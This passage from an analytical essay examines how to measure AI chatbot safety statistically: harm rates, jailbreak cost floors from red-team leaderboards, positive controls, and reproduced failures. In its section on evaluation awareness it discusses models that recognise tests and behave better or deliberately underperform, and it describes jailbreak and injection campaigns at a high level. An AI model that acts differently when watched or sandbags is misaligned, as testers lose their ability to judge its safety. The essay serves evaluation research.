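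OpenAI published the percentage reductions it measured in real traffic, but not the underlying rates. A 65 percent reduction could mean a fall from 10 percent of sensitive conversations to 3.5 percent, or from 0.1 percent to 0.035 percent. Outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on the harm rate from these figures, though OpenAI presumably has the data to do so. A random sample of 3,000 real messages about suicide with no harmful answers would put the harm rate below 0.1 percent. If 0.05 percent of messages are about suicide, OpenAI would have to search about six million messages to find that many, which is feasible at ChatGPT's scale.

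The hard part is finding the relevant messages, which requires a detector. Suppose it catches 80 percent of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. If 500 messages in a million show such signs, the detector finds 400 of them and raises about 1,000 false alarms, which people can discard. The 100 missed messages are a bigger problem, since they are probably the indirect ones that the chatbot is also most likely to misread. Even if all 400 detected messages got a good answer, the harm rate for the category could still be as high as 20 percent. To lower that upper limit, the developer would have to read a random sample of the messages the detector didn't flag, and very few of those would be relevant.

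OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* that some content had escaped its blocks, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity. If a developer uses the same classifier to block harmful content and to count it, the count will also leave out the failures that get past the block.

Raters may also disagree about what counts as a failure. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time, so one clinician could find no failures in a sample where another found several. A developer would need to state whose verdict counted, or treat a response as harmful if any clinician objected.

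Real traffic also provides evidence only after people have received the answers. This delay was tolerable for a model that flattered its users for four days, and a limited release can reduce the number of people exposed. But a developer can't wait for an answer that helps someone make chemical weapons to appear in the logs. A random sample is unlikely to include the few people who would seriously seek such help, and they may word their messages to escape the detector.

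## Determined attackers and models that recognise a test

The few people who seriously want help with a weapon are unlikely to give up after one refusal. They can rephrase, learn from each reply and share whatever works. A harm rate is an average over a set of prompts, so even an accurate one doesn't measure what such a person can get from the model after repeated attempts.

Suppose there are 10,000 ways to word a forbidden request, and one always gets a harmful answer while the others never do. The harm rate over the whole set is 0.01 percent. A test of 500 wordings picked at random would find no harmful answers 95 percent of the time, and the tester's upper bound of 0.6 percent on the harm rate would be correct. But anyone who knows the wording that works would get a harmful answer every time.

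Only the effort of finding that wording protects the public. Someone who tried the wordings in random order would need about 5,000 attempts on average. If each refusal let them rule out half of the remaining wordings, 14 attempts would be enough. Real refusals seldom reveal that much, but an attacker who adapts can still be far quicker than one who guesses. A clean run on fixed prompts doesn't show how much quicker, so the tester has to measure directly how many attempts, how many hours or how much money an attack takes.

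In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues estimated that cost for several leading models on behalf of FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. As a baseline, they sent each harmful request ten times without disguise. Every model refused almost all the chemistry and explosives requests, so a benchmark of direct requests in those areas would have given them all a clean or nearly clean result. The researchers then searched for reusable attacks. Finding one that worked on most chemistry requests cost an estimated $102 for Grok 4.5 and $307 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found no reusable attack against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

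Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office saw a similar gap when they covertly tested the four most widely used chatbots. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock*, all four refused at first, but each produced a viable attack plan in under 12 hours. Digital Trends' *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon* reports the view of Amy Chang, who leads research on AI threats at Cisco, that no protection is complete against a sufficiently persistent user. If she is right, no test will support the claim that determined attackers get nothing, but testers can still measure how much effort an attack takes and how much harmful material it yields.

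### What a failed attack is worth

Suppose a skilled team spends a week trying to get help with chemical weapons from a model and fails. That is good news only if the team would probably have succeeded against a faulty model. Kaur writes *q₁* for the chance that a procedure draws harm from a model with an unacceptable fault, and *q₀* for the chance that it does so from an acceptable model. An acceptable model can still produce an apparent success if the judge raises a false alarm, or if the team finds a lapse too minor to matter. After *n* independent failures, the likelihood ratio is

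[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

A benchmark is the special case where each attempt is a single prompt and the two chances are the two harm rates. Kaur measures the evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds that the model is acceptable. The table shows her examples, with a row added for a single campaign of the less discriminating kind. She chose the numbers to show how the formula behaves, and they don't describe any real procedure.

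| Procedure | Failed trials | *q₁* | *q₀* | Odds shift towards "acceptable" | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of AdvBench's size | 520 prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 | 0.38 |
| Discriminating campaign | 1 campaign | 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 3.17 |
| Discriminating campaign | 5 campaigns | 90% | 10% | 59,049 to 1 | 15.85 |
| Campaign that breaks nearly everything | 1 campaign | 90% | 85% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.58 |
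| Campaign that breaks nearly everything | 5 campaigns | 90% | 85% | 7.6 to 1 | 2.92 |

One failed discriminating campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts at the benchmark's harm rates. The other kind of campaign breaks faulty models just as often, but it also breaks 85 percent of acceptable ones, so five of its failures provide less evidence than one failure of a discriminating campaign. To judge how informative a failed attack is, the tester therefore needs to know how often the attack succeeds against acceptable models as well as faulty ones.

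Five failures by a team that breaks nearly every model should puzzle the tester, though. On Kaur's figures, they would happen about once in 100,000 times with a faulty model and once in 13,000 times with an acceptable one. When a result is that improbable under both hypotheses, both may be wrong. The model could be far harder to break than the tester assumed an acceptable one would be, or the procedure could have stopped working, perhaps because the developer had blocked the team's account. The tester can't detect either possibility from the likelihood ratio, because it compares only the two hypotheses the tester started with.

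A week-long campaign may include hundreds of prompts, but it counts as one trial because the team writes each prompt in response to the last reply, and all the prompts share the team's ideas and blind spots. If a tester counted 100 linked failures as 100 independent trials, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 percent on the success rate. But a single failed campaign is compatible with up to 95 percent of such campaigns succeeding. Kaur thinks counting linked prompts as independent trials is the most likely way for evaluators to misapply her method in their own favour.

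A second campaign counts as a separate trial only if it starts with a different operator or random seed and carries nothing over from the first. If five such campaigns all fail, the upper bound on the share that would succeed is 45 percent. It takes 59 failures, with no successes, to bring that bound below 5 percent.

### Checking that the attack works

The tester can't estimate *q₁* from the model under test, because nobody knows whether that model has the fault. Attack tests therefore need a positive control, a model known to have the fault. Without one, a failed campaign could mean that the team wasn't very good. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

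A few controls give only a rough estimate of *q₁*. If the procedure finds the fault in every one of *m* independent controls, the tester can be 95 percent confident that *q₁* is at least 0.05^(1/m). The next table uses this lower bound, with *q₀* at 10 percent, to show how much evidence one failed campaign would provide.

| Controls, with the fault found in all of them | Lowest plausible *q₁* | Odds shift from one failed campaign |
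|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 5 | 55% | 2.0 to 1 |
| 10 | 74% | 3.5 to 1 |
| 29 | 90% | 9.2 to 1 |

To justify the 90 percent in Kaur's example, a laboratory would have to test 29 controls and miss none. Each control would also need a fault about as hard to find as the one the tester is worried about.

SecureBio, which assesses how AI could contribute to biological risks, had access to several versions of an OpenAI model with different safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one version with no biological safeguards. A version like this is a good control for some purposes. If it answers harmful questions that the full product refuses, the product's refusals aren't due to inability, and the tester can check that the judge flags the answers. But because it lacks these safeguards, it can't show whether a team is good at getting past them.

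SecureBio also tested an early version with the separate biological filters off, so that only the model's own training to refuse was meant to protect it. This version rarely refused one set of biological misuse requests, though the versions with full safeguards refused the same task throughout. Someone who tested only the finished product would have seen no sign that one layer of protection was failing. An attacker who got past the filters would have met little further resistance. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request in the set even without the filters.

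### FAR.AI's leaderboard

Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on strong and weak models, so their results include rough controls. Their toolkit has 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 picked by an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

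Timm and colleagues first tested each attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that did well enough went on to a larger sample and then to all 72 requests in the domain. The researchers called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 percent of those 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
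|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over about $14,000 |

The test of Claude Fable 5 took place in the week of 13 July 2026, after the June dispute over its suspension, so the results apply to the system as it was in July.

Grok and Gemini serve as positive controls. The same attacks worked on them, so the zeros for the other two models can't be explained by a toolkit that never works. But Grok and Gemini were easy to break, and the search was much less likely to find a rarer weakness. If 1.8 percent of combinations work, as with Gemini, 1,000 random attacks are practically certain to include one that does. If only one in 10,000 works, the chance is 9.5 percent. Zero successes in 1,000 attacks puts the share of working combinations below 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence,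 so almost 300,000 out of 100 million combinations could still work.

The expert-guided attacks are a stronger test than the random ones. They succeeded about 12 times as often against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini, so 500 failed expert-guided attacks are more reassuring than another 500 failed random ones would have been. However, one person chose all the expert-guided attacks, so none of them test for anything that person overlooked.

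At least one of the models with a zero may still have had such a weakness. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. Unless OpenAI changed its safeguards between the two tests, FAR.AI's search missed a weakness.

Biology has the weakest controls, because the search found no universal jailbreaks there for any of the four models. The only ones it found in biology were ten expert-guided attacks on the older Grok 4.3. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave attributes the pattern partly to timing. Developers started their work on safeguards with biology and focused their voluntary commitments on it. The drop from ten jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 to none on Grok 4.5 fits that explanation.

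The automated judge may also have undercounted successes. Human labels on 600 responses showed that it had missed 20 of 60 successful attacks in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67 percent on average, below the 75 percent needed to count as universal. Ten attacks on Grok 4.3 still met that threshold, so the misses can't be spread evenly over all attacks. Across the five domains, the judge missed 23.6 percent of successes. At that rate, an attack would have to work on about 98 percent of requests to score 75 percent.

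Nobody knows how often the judge would miss a successful attack on a well-defended model, because the 200 labelled responses from the two strong models in that check, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, contained none. Timm and colleagues acknowledge the misses and argue that they don't affect the ranking. That seems right, since the judge missed similar shares of the successful attacks on Gemini and Grok 4.3, and the gap between hundreds of jailbreaks and none is very wide. The misses matter more for the narrower claim that a model has no universal jailbreak in biology.

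### Why FAR.AI claims a cost floor

Where the search found no successful attack, Timm and colleagues report with 95 percent confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200. By the rule of three, zero successes in 1,000 attacks are compatible with an average of up to three successes per 1,000, so an attacker trying random combinations would need at least 333 tries on average. The researchers convert those tries to dollars using the price of the queries.

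The floor applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If three combinations in 1,000 work, an attacker has a 26 percent chance of finding one within the first 100 tries, for less than a third of the average cost.

The $14,200 figure is also inexact, because Timm and colleagues give it both for an attacker who tests every combination on 103 requests and for one who first tries each combination on eight requests and drops the failures. By their formula, dropping failures early should make the search up to 13 times cheaper when almost nothing passes the first stage. The true minimum cost could therefore be much lower or higher, depending on which attacker the figure describes. They also caution that the figure assumes access to their toolkit, so it is more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

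The biggest reason for caution is that the leaderboard uses only fixed attacks, not ones that adapt to the target's replies. Timm and colleagues write that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, but that running them across so many requests would cost too much. An attacker who learns from refusals might find a jailbreak for less than the floor, and we can't tell how much less from the 1,500 fixed attacks.

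If a model fails the test, people can break it with known techniques that other developers already block, while a pass shows that it resisted a particular set of attacks. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore describes the bar as a minimum standard and says a pass is "not a certificate of safety". The test also doesn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, so it can't show how much they would have helped an attacker.

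### What persistence adds

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. It includes the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. The chance is 1.4 percent in chemistry and 2.9 percent in biology for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 5.7 and 6.2 percent for Gemini 4 Neon.

If attempts were independent, 50 of them would give a 51 percent chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra in chemistry and 77 percent in biology. Against Gemini 4 Neon, the chance would be about 95 percent in both. In practice, 50 variations on one bad idea may all fail, while an attacker who learns from each reply may need far fewer attempts. The tracker did find that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica, which drew on TechCrunch's reporting.

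The tracker also covers a separate kind of attack, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads. It counts a failure if any of 15 attacks succeeds. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3 percent of the time on that measure. If the attacks were independent, this would be equivalent to a success rate of about 17 percent per attack.

Success also varies greatly between people. Gray Swan runs public competitions in which participants attack anonymous models for prizes. The totals it displays with its November 2026 competition are 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, with 157,308 successes (2.8 percent). Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at all, averaging 133 successes each.

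If every attempt had the same 2.8 percent chance of success, anyone who made a few hundred would almost certainly have succeeded at least once, and participants made about 1,260 on average. Some probably tried a few times and left, so persistence may explain part of the difference, and skill the rest. The 2.8 percent rate therefore doesn't describe the typical participant or the most dangerous one. Attackers broke even the most resistant model in that competition, GPT-6.1 Terra, in 0.3 percent of attempts. A developer who ran 100 of those attempts, chosen at random, would have had about a 74 percent chance of a clean result.

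### Models that recognise a test

A failed attack or a clean benchmark is evidence about real use only if the model behaves the same way with testers as with other users. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, makes that assumption less reliable. Recognition matters only if it changes the model's answers. The model might behave better during the test, or hide an ability that would lead its developer to restrict it. Kaur cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect.

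The simplest way to measure awareness is to show a model a mixture of test prompts and real conversations and ask it which are which. The question itself suggests the idea of a test, so the score measures what the model can recognise when prompted, and it may not make the distinction unprompted. Testers can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test, but this misses any recognition the model doesn't write down. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can look for a pattern that separates tests from real use, though the pattern may reflect something else that tests have in common, such as tidy wording.

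None of these measurements shows how much the harm rate changes when the model recognises a test, and the meaning of a clean result depends on that change. In the worst case, a model never fails on a prompt that it recognises. If it recognises each prompt independently of the other prompts and of how risky the prompt is, the tester can divide the usual upper bound by the share of prompts that the model doesn't recognise. The same correction applies when a judge misses some harmful answers.

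| Share of test prompts that the model recognises | Upper bound after 1,000 clean trials | After 10,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.30% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0.60% | 0.06% |
| 90% | 3.0% | 0.30% |
| 99% | 30% | 3.0% |
| all | no limit | no limit |

A larger test still helps if the model takes some of the prompts for real messages. If it recognises every prompt as a test, the tester learns only how it behaves in tests. Another million prompts from the same source would make that estimate more precise but would not show how the model behaves elsewhere.

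A model may also recognise the test as a whole, perhaps from a system prompt that every trial shares. Suppose an unsafe model has a harm rate of 1 percent in real use and a 50 percent chance of recognising the entire run, in which case it never fails. Its chance of a clean run of 500 is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99^500 = 50.3%.

A clean run is about twice as likely from a model that never gives harmful answers as from the unsafe model. If the unsafe model never recognised the test, a clean run would be 152 times as likely from the safe one. Increasing the test to 50,000 prompts leaves the ratio at 2 to 1, because the unsafe model passes half of all runs regardless of their length.

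Kaur makes the same point in general terms. If a model infers that it is being tested and adopts one strategy for all its answers, those answers can't show more about its safety than the choice of strategy does. Combining several kinds of test doesn't remove this limit if the model uses the same strategy in all of them.

Evaluation awareness also undermines positive controls. A campaign might succeed against 90 percent of faulty reference models that don't recognise tests. If a faulty target recognises the campaign half the time and then behaves perfectly, the chance of finding its fault falls to 45 percent. With *q₀* at 10 percent, one failed campaign then favours the acceptable model by 1.6 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Kaur calls this the sharpest form of the problem for her framework, because a tester who measured *q₁* correctly on the controls would still overstate the evidence.

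Testers can make tests look more like real use, for example by starting from real conversations and letting the new model write the next reply. They can also run the same requests with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results. This comparison is difficult when failures are rare. If removing the signs raised the harm rate from zero to 0.1 percent, 1,000 trials without them would still show no failures 37 percent of the time. Testers need fewer trials if they use borderline requests that the model sometimes refuses and sometimes grants, but they then have to assume that recognising a test affects the model's response to serious requests in the same way.

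Researchers with access to the model's internals can also try to suppress the pattern associated with tests and see whether harmful answers become more common. An increase would mean that the original clean result was misleading. If there is no increase, the model may be equally safe when it detects no test, or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong pattern. A positive control would help here too, such as a model trained to behave badly only when it detects no sign of a test. If the method doesn't expose that model, a negative result on another model is little evidence that it is safe.

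Test awareness is probably less of a worry for attacks like FAR.AI's than for ordinary conversations. A criminal using the same toolkit would send much the same messages as the testers, so a model that refused the testers because their messages looked artificial would probably refuse the criminal too. A scripted message from an imaginary person in distress is easier to tell from a real one, because real people mention names, places and earlier conversations. A model that can distinguish the two could answer the script more carefully than it answers the real person.

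## How much one reproduced failure counts

Suppose a developer has 500 clean answers about self-harm, and then an outside tester finds a prompt that gets the same model to encourage it. The tester sends the prompt again and gets another harmful answer. These two answers disprove any claim that the model never encourages self-harm, but its harm rate may well still be below 1 percent.

### Claims that a model never does something or can't do it

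The philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on the idea that no number of observations can prove a universal law, but one genuine exception refutes it. "The model never encourages self-harm" and "the model cannot supply a working method for making a nerve agent" are both claims of this kind. After one genuine failure, a million clean tests would show that failures are rare, but the claim it refuted would still be false.

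A Bayesian calculation leads to the same conclusion. After 500 clean trials, the tester in the earlier example was 99.8 percent sure that the harm rate was exactly zero. A genuine failure is impossible at that rate, so one failure on the 501st trial reduces that probability to zero. The tester is now certain that the rate is above zero, and their average estimate of it is 0.4 percent.

The hard part is establishing that the failure is real. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper accepted that in practice a single conflicting observation is never enough to refute a theory, because bias and measurement error can produce false conflicts. He required that other people be able to test the observation. He compared accepting it to a jury's verdict, which follows agreed rules and can still be overturned.

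Physics World's *Finding the flaw in falsifiability* argues that it would have been irrational to suspend Einstein's theory of relativity because one experimenter, Miller, got a result that contradicted it. That example gives a developer little reason to dismiss a reported failure. Relativity had a great deal of other evidence behind it, but 500 clean answers don't strongly support the claim that a model never fails. It should therefore take less evidence to convince a reader that the failure is real.

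A reproduced failure disproves the claim that a model never breaks its developer's rules, but it may not disprove the claim that the model cannot supply a working method for causing harm. For example, the user's prompt may have already contained the dangerous steps and the model only tidied them up, or the recipe may not work. An expert has to check what the model added and whether it is correct.

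### Claims about a rate

Against a claim that the harm rate is below some figure, a failure in a random sample is one count among many. If the tester fixed the number of trials *n* in advance and exactly one of them was harmful, the 95 percent upper bound is the rate *p* that solves

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05.

The first term is the chance of no failures and the second is the chance of exactly one. For a large test of n trials, the solution is about 4.7/n, compared with 3/n for a clean run.

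| Harmful answers in 500 trials | 95% upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60% |
| 1 | 0.95% |
| 2 | 1.25% |
| 5 | 2.09% |

A developer with one failure in 500 trials can still claim a harm rate below 1 percent, but no longer one below 0.6 percent. To claim 0.6 percent again, the developer would need 293 more trials without a second failure, for a total of 793.

One failure in 500 tests should reassure a tester who feared a harm rate of 1 percent and disappoint one who hoped for 0.01 percent. The chance of exactly one failure is 3.3 percent if the harm rate is 1 percent, 30.3 percent if it is 0.1 percent, and 4.8 percent if it is 0.01 percent. The result therefore favours a rate of 0.1 percent over 1 percent by about 9 to 1, and over 0.01 percent by about 6 to 1.

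| Harmful answers in 500 | Comparing 1% with 0.1% | Comparing 0.1% with 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | favours 0.1% by 92 to 1 | favours 0.01% by 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 | favours 0.1% by 9 to 1 | favours 0.1% by 6 to 1 |
| 2 | favours 1% by 1.1 to 1 | favours 0.1% by 64 to 1 |
| 3 | favours 1% by 11 to 1 | favours 0.1% by about 640 to 1 |

In both columns, replacing one clean trial with a failure multiplies the odds in favour of the higher harm rate by about ten, because a failure is ten times as likely at that rate. The columns differ because of the clean trials. At a harm rate of 1 percent, the tester should have seen about five failures in 500 trials, so seeing only one is evidence against that rate. At 0.01 percent, the tester should probably have seen none.

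### Kaur's crossing rate

Kaur claims in her abstract that above a certain harm rate, a clean benchmark outweighs a single reproduced failure. A developer could use such a rule to answer any critic who has an embarrassing example, so the claim needs checking.

She again compares an unacceptable rate *p* with an acceptable rate *rp*, where *r* is one half. If a run of *n* trials contains exactly one failure, the likelihood ratio is

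(1/r) × [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^(n − 1).

The failure contributes the factor 1/r, because it is that many times as likely at the unacceptable rate. The remaining clean trials contribute the rest. On a logarithmic scale, a fully clean run shifts belief towards the acceptable rate by about np(1 − r). A run with one failure shifts it towards the unacceptable rate by about ln(1/r) − np(1 − r). The two shifts are the same size when

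p = ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)).

For 520 prompts, this crossing rate is 0.133 percent, or 1 in 750. The algebra is correct, but Kaur's results table gives only the size of each shift, and the direction matters too. The next table adds the direction and a row for 0.2 percent.

| Unacceptable rate | Clean run of 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for acceptable | 6.8 to 1 for acceptable |
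| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for acceptable | 1.8 to 1 for acceptable |
| 0.2% | 1.7 to 1 for acceptable | 1.2 to 1 for unacceptable |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for acceptable | 1.5 to 1 for unacceptable |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for acceptable | 1.9 to 1 for unacceptable |

When the unacceptable rate is 0.267 percent, twice the crossing rate, a single failure is not evidence either way. Above that, a single failure favours the safer hypothesis, as Kaur acknowledges, because the unacceptable rate would have produced more failures. Her main example uses a rate of 1 percent, where she reports that a clean run provides 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harm. Both results favour the acceptable model at that rate, so the clean run does not outweigh the harm. A clean run is stronger evidence than a conflicting failure only at rates between 0.133 and 0.267 percent, and even there neither result shifts the odds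 by more than a factor of two.

The crossing rate also depends on which rate the tester calls acceptable. If the acceptable rate is a tenth of the unacceptable one, the crossing rate for 520 prompts rises to 0.246 percent. One failure looks like weak evidence in Kaur's table largely because she compares rates that differ by a factor of two, so a failure can at most double the odds. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1 percent and the acceptable one is a hundredth of that, a clean run of 520 favours the acceptable rate by 1.7 to 1, while one failure favours the unacceptable rate by 60 to 1.

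A more basic problem is that the calculation covers the wrong event, one harmful answer within the 520 trials. In the usual dispute, the benchmark came out clean and somebody else found a failure by another method. The tester therefore has to combine the two pieces of evidence instead of asking which would have been stronger alone.

Kaur discusses a reproduced failure in a separate calculation about whether the model is capable of the output. She gives its likelihood ratio as 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure would report a reproduced failure from an incapable model. If ε is 1 percent, the finding favours capability by 100 to 1. That assumes the procedure always succeeds on a capable model; if it succeeds half the time, the ratio is 50 to 1. Kaur rightly warns against comparing this ratio with a clean benchmark's, because one concerns capability and the other concerns a rate.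 However, she blurs this distinction in her abstract, where she applies the crossing rate to a "reproduced failure".

### Whether clean tests can show inability

A clean run gives meaningful evidence of inability if the search was strong. Kaur says a clean run gives practically none, but her later formula for attack campaigns implies otherwise for strong searches.

Suppose a search succeeds against 90 percent of models that have a dangerous ability and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of models that lack it. The search then fails on 10 percent of capable models and 99 percent of incapable ones, so a failed search is 9.9 times as likely if the model lacks the ability than if it has it. Two independent failures are about 98 times as likely.

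The best candidate for such a search is a version of the model trained not to refuse. If experts work with it for weeks and still can't get a usable method for making a weapon, their failure can't be due to refusals. They would still need a positive control to show that their search works on a capable model.

### Failures found at random and failures found by search

The bound of 0.95 percent applies to one failure among 500 prompts drawn at random, not to a failure that someone went looking for. Suppose a red-teamer tries 300 prompts, changing each in response to the last refusal, and the 301st works. The red-teamer chose that prompt because it seemed likely to work, so it isn't a random draw from the developer's source or from real use. Reporting a harm rate of 1 in 301 would therefore be wrong, as would adding the failure to the developer's clean run and reporting 1 in 501.

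The finding does show that a working prompt exists. If the red-teamer reports all 301 attempts, readers also get some idea of how much effort it takes to find one, at least for a person with that skill. If only the successful prompt is published, readers can't tell how long it took to find. Chouldechova and colleagues note that people traditionally used red teaming to learn which weaknesses a system has and which attacks work, and only more recently to calculate rates. A single failure found by searching is good evidence that a weakness exists and an attack works, but it is almost useless for calculating a rate.

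A reproduced failure can mislead people who compare models. If a tester develops a prompt against one model and then tries it on a second, the second has an advantage because nobody searched for its weaknesses. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish direct attacks, developed using the target model itself, from transfer attacks, developed using another model. A fair comparison would need to use the same kind of attack and the same amount of effort on both models.

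A successful search for failures is stronger evidence against a model when the same search rarely succeeds on other models. With Kaur's illustrative figures, one success by the discriminating campaign multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by nine, while one success by the campaign that breaks nearly every model multiplies them by only 1.06. Either success would refute a claim that nobody can break the model, but the second gives little reason to think this model is worse than the rest.

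### What repeating the test adds

A flagged answer should be rechecked before anyone uses it to calculate a harm rate. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 0.1 percent of the time, and an automated judge catches 80 percent of them but also flags 1 percent of harmless answers. In 100,000 answers, it will correctly flag about 80 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so a flagged answer has only a 7 percent chance of being harmful. If a second judge with the same error rates also flags it, the chance rises to 86 percent, provided the judges' mistakes are independent. But two language models may well misjudge the same answer, such as a grim fictional scene, so a person should read it too.

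A judge that mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one will probably make the same mistake with the next, similar answer, so sending the prompt again may not reveal the error. Repeating the prompt is still useful for ruling out other accidents, such as a corrupted log or a test run with the wrong settings, and for finding out how often the model fails on it.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much verdicts change when the same prompt is repeated. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered each of 876 harmful prompts 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choice of words). A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts received more than one label. Even at a temperature of zero, where the model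 always picks the most likely next word, 5 to 12 percent did. Larsen attributes the changes at temperature zero to the judge and to small differences in how the hardware does its arithmetic.

The judge accounted for some of the instability. For Llama 3.1 8B, one judge gave more than one label to 32 percent of prompts, and another did so for 27 percent. Copyright prompts were the least stable and self-harm prompts the most stable, though only 15 prompts concerned self-harm. Many of the changes were between refusal and partial help, so not all of them were switches from safe to dangerous behaviour.

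A failure that doesn't recur may just be rare. A prompt that produces harm once in 1,000 attempts will give 20 clean repeats 98 percent of the time, and 20 clean repeats are compatible with a harm rate of up to 14 percent for that prompt. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* makes a similar point about conventional software, where a failure may depend on conditions that are hard to observe, such as the activity of other programs on the same computer. With a chatbot, the hidden condition could be an earlier message, a different system prompt or an unannounced update. A tester who wants others to reproduce a failure has to record all of these.

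To estimate the harm rate for one prompt, the tester should leave out the failure that first drew attention to it. The tester picked the prompt because it had failed, so that failure was certain to be in the count. Suppose the prompt's true harm rate is 1 percent, and the tester sends it ten more times and gets ten clean answers. Including the first failure gives an estimate of one in 11, or about 9 percent, which is about nine times the true rate.

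If five of ten new answers to the prompt are harmful, the 95 percent interval for its harm rate runs from 19 to 81 percent. Multiplying the prompt's harm rate by its share of real messages gives the amount it adds to the harm rate in real use. A prompt that fails half the time but makes up one message in a million adds 1 harmful answer in 2 million messages. A family of prompts that fails once in 1,000 times but makes up 1 percent of messages adds 1 in 100,000, 20 times as much.

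The same calculation applies to the Claude 2 prompt mentioned earlier, which disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses. As one of 328 test prompts, it added about 0.15 percentage points to that test's per-response rate. Its effect in real use could have been far smaller or larger, depending on how often people sent similar prompts.

"Something similar" is hard to define, because hardly anyone will send exactly the same words, and Angell and colleagues showed how much rewording can change the rate. The tester therefore has to average over realistic rewordings. Publishing the prompt can also raise the harm rate in real use, even if the model hasn't changed, because a wording that nobody used before may become common once it is on social media.

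Jones and colleagues separate the risk of the worst prompt from what they call aggregate risk, the chance that at least one answer is harmful when each of *n* prompts gets one answer. If the prompts have elicitation probabilities e₁, e₂ and so on, the aggregate risk is

1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ).

If 1,000 prompts each have a 0.1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer, running each one once has a 63 percent chance of producing at least one harmful answer, although a tester who retried any one of the prompts would probably see nothing wrong. A failure that reproduces easily is therefore strong evidence about the worst prompts, but much weaker evidence about the many slight risks that may together produce most of the harm. Testers are most likely to dismiss failures from these slight risks as accidents.

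### Severe tests

Philosophers have proposed another way to decide how much evidence a pass provides, which also helps with models that developers have repaired. Mayo (2025), in *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests*, calls a test severe when it would probably have shown a claim to be false if the claim were false. That probability is the severity with which the claim has passed. As a minimum requirement, Mayo (2024) says in seminar slides that there is no evidence for a claim if little or nothing was done that would have exposed a flaw in it.

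If we claim that the harm rate is below some figure, the severity of the test is the chance that it would have produced more failures than it did had the harm rate equaled that figure. The table shows the severity for 500 independent trials.

| Claim | Severity after no failures | Severity after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate below 1% | 99.3% | 96.0% |
| Harm rate below 0.5% | 91.8% | 71.3% |
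| Harm rate below 0.1% | 39.4% | 9.0% |
| Harm rate below 0.01% | 4.9% | 0.1% |

The 95 percent upper bound is the harm rate at which severity reaches 95 percent. A single failure hardly affects the claim that the rate is below 1 percent, but it leaves little support for the claim that the rate is below 0.1 percent, which even a clean run would barely have tested.

Unlike a likelihood ratio, severity doesn't measure which of two rates the data favour. The post *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing (iv)* (2022) stresses that severe testing takes alternatives into account but isn't a comparative method. One failure in 500 favours 0.1 percent over 1 percent by 9 to 1, but it isn't good evidence that the harm rate is 0.1 percent or less. That claim has a severity of only 9 percent, because a model with a rate slightly above 0.1 percent would very often do just as well.

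Mayo also argues that searching through data for a favourable result makes errors more likely, even if the final calculation looks the same. This applies to a developer who reports only the cleanest category and to a critic who tests 50 models, finds one that fails and presents it as unusually dangerous. The failure still refutes a claim that the model never fails this way, but the claim that it is worse than the others has not passed a serious test.

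### Repairing the model and testing it again

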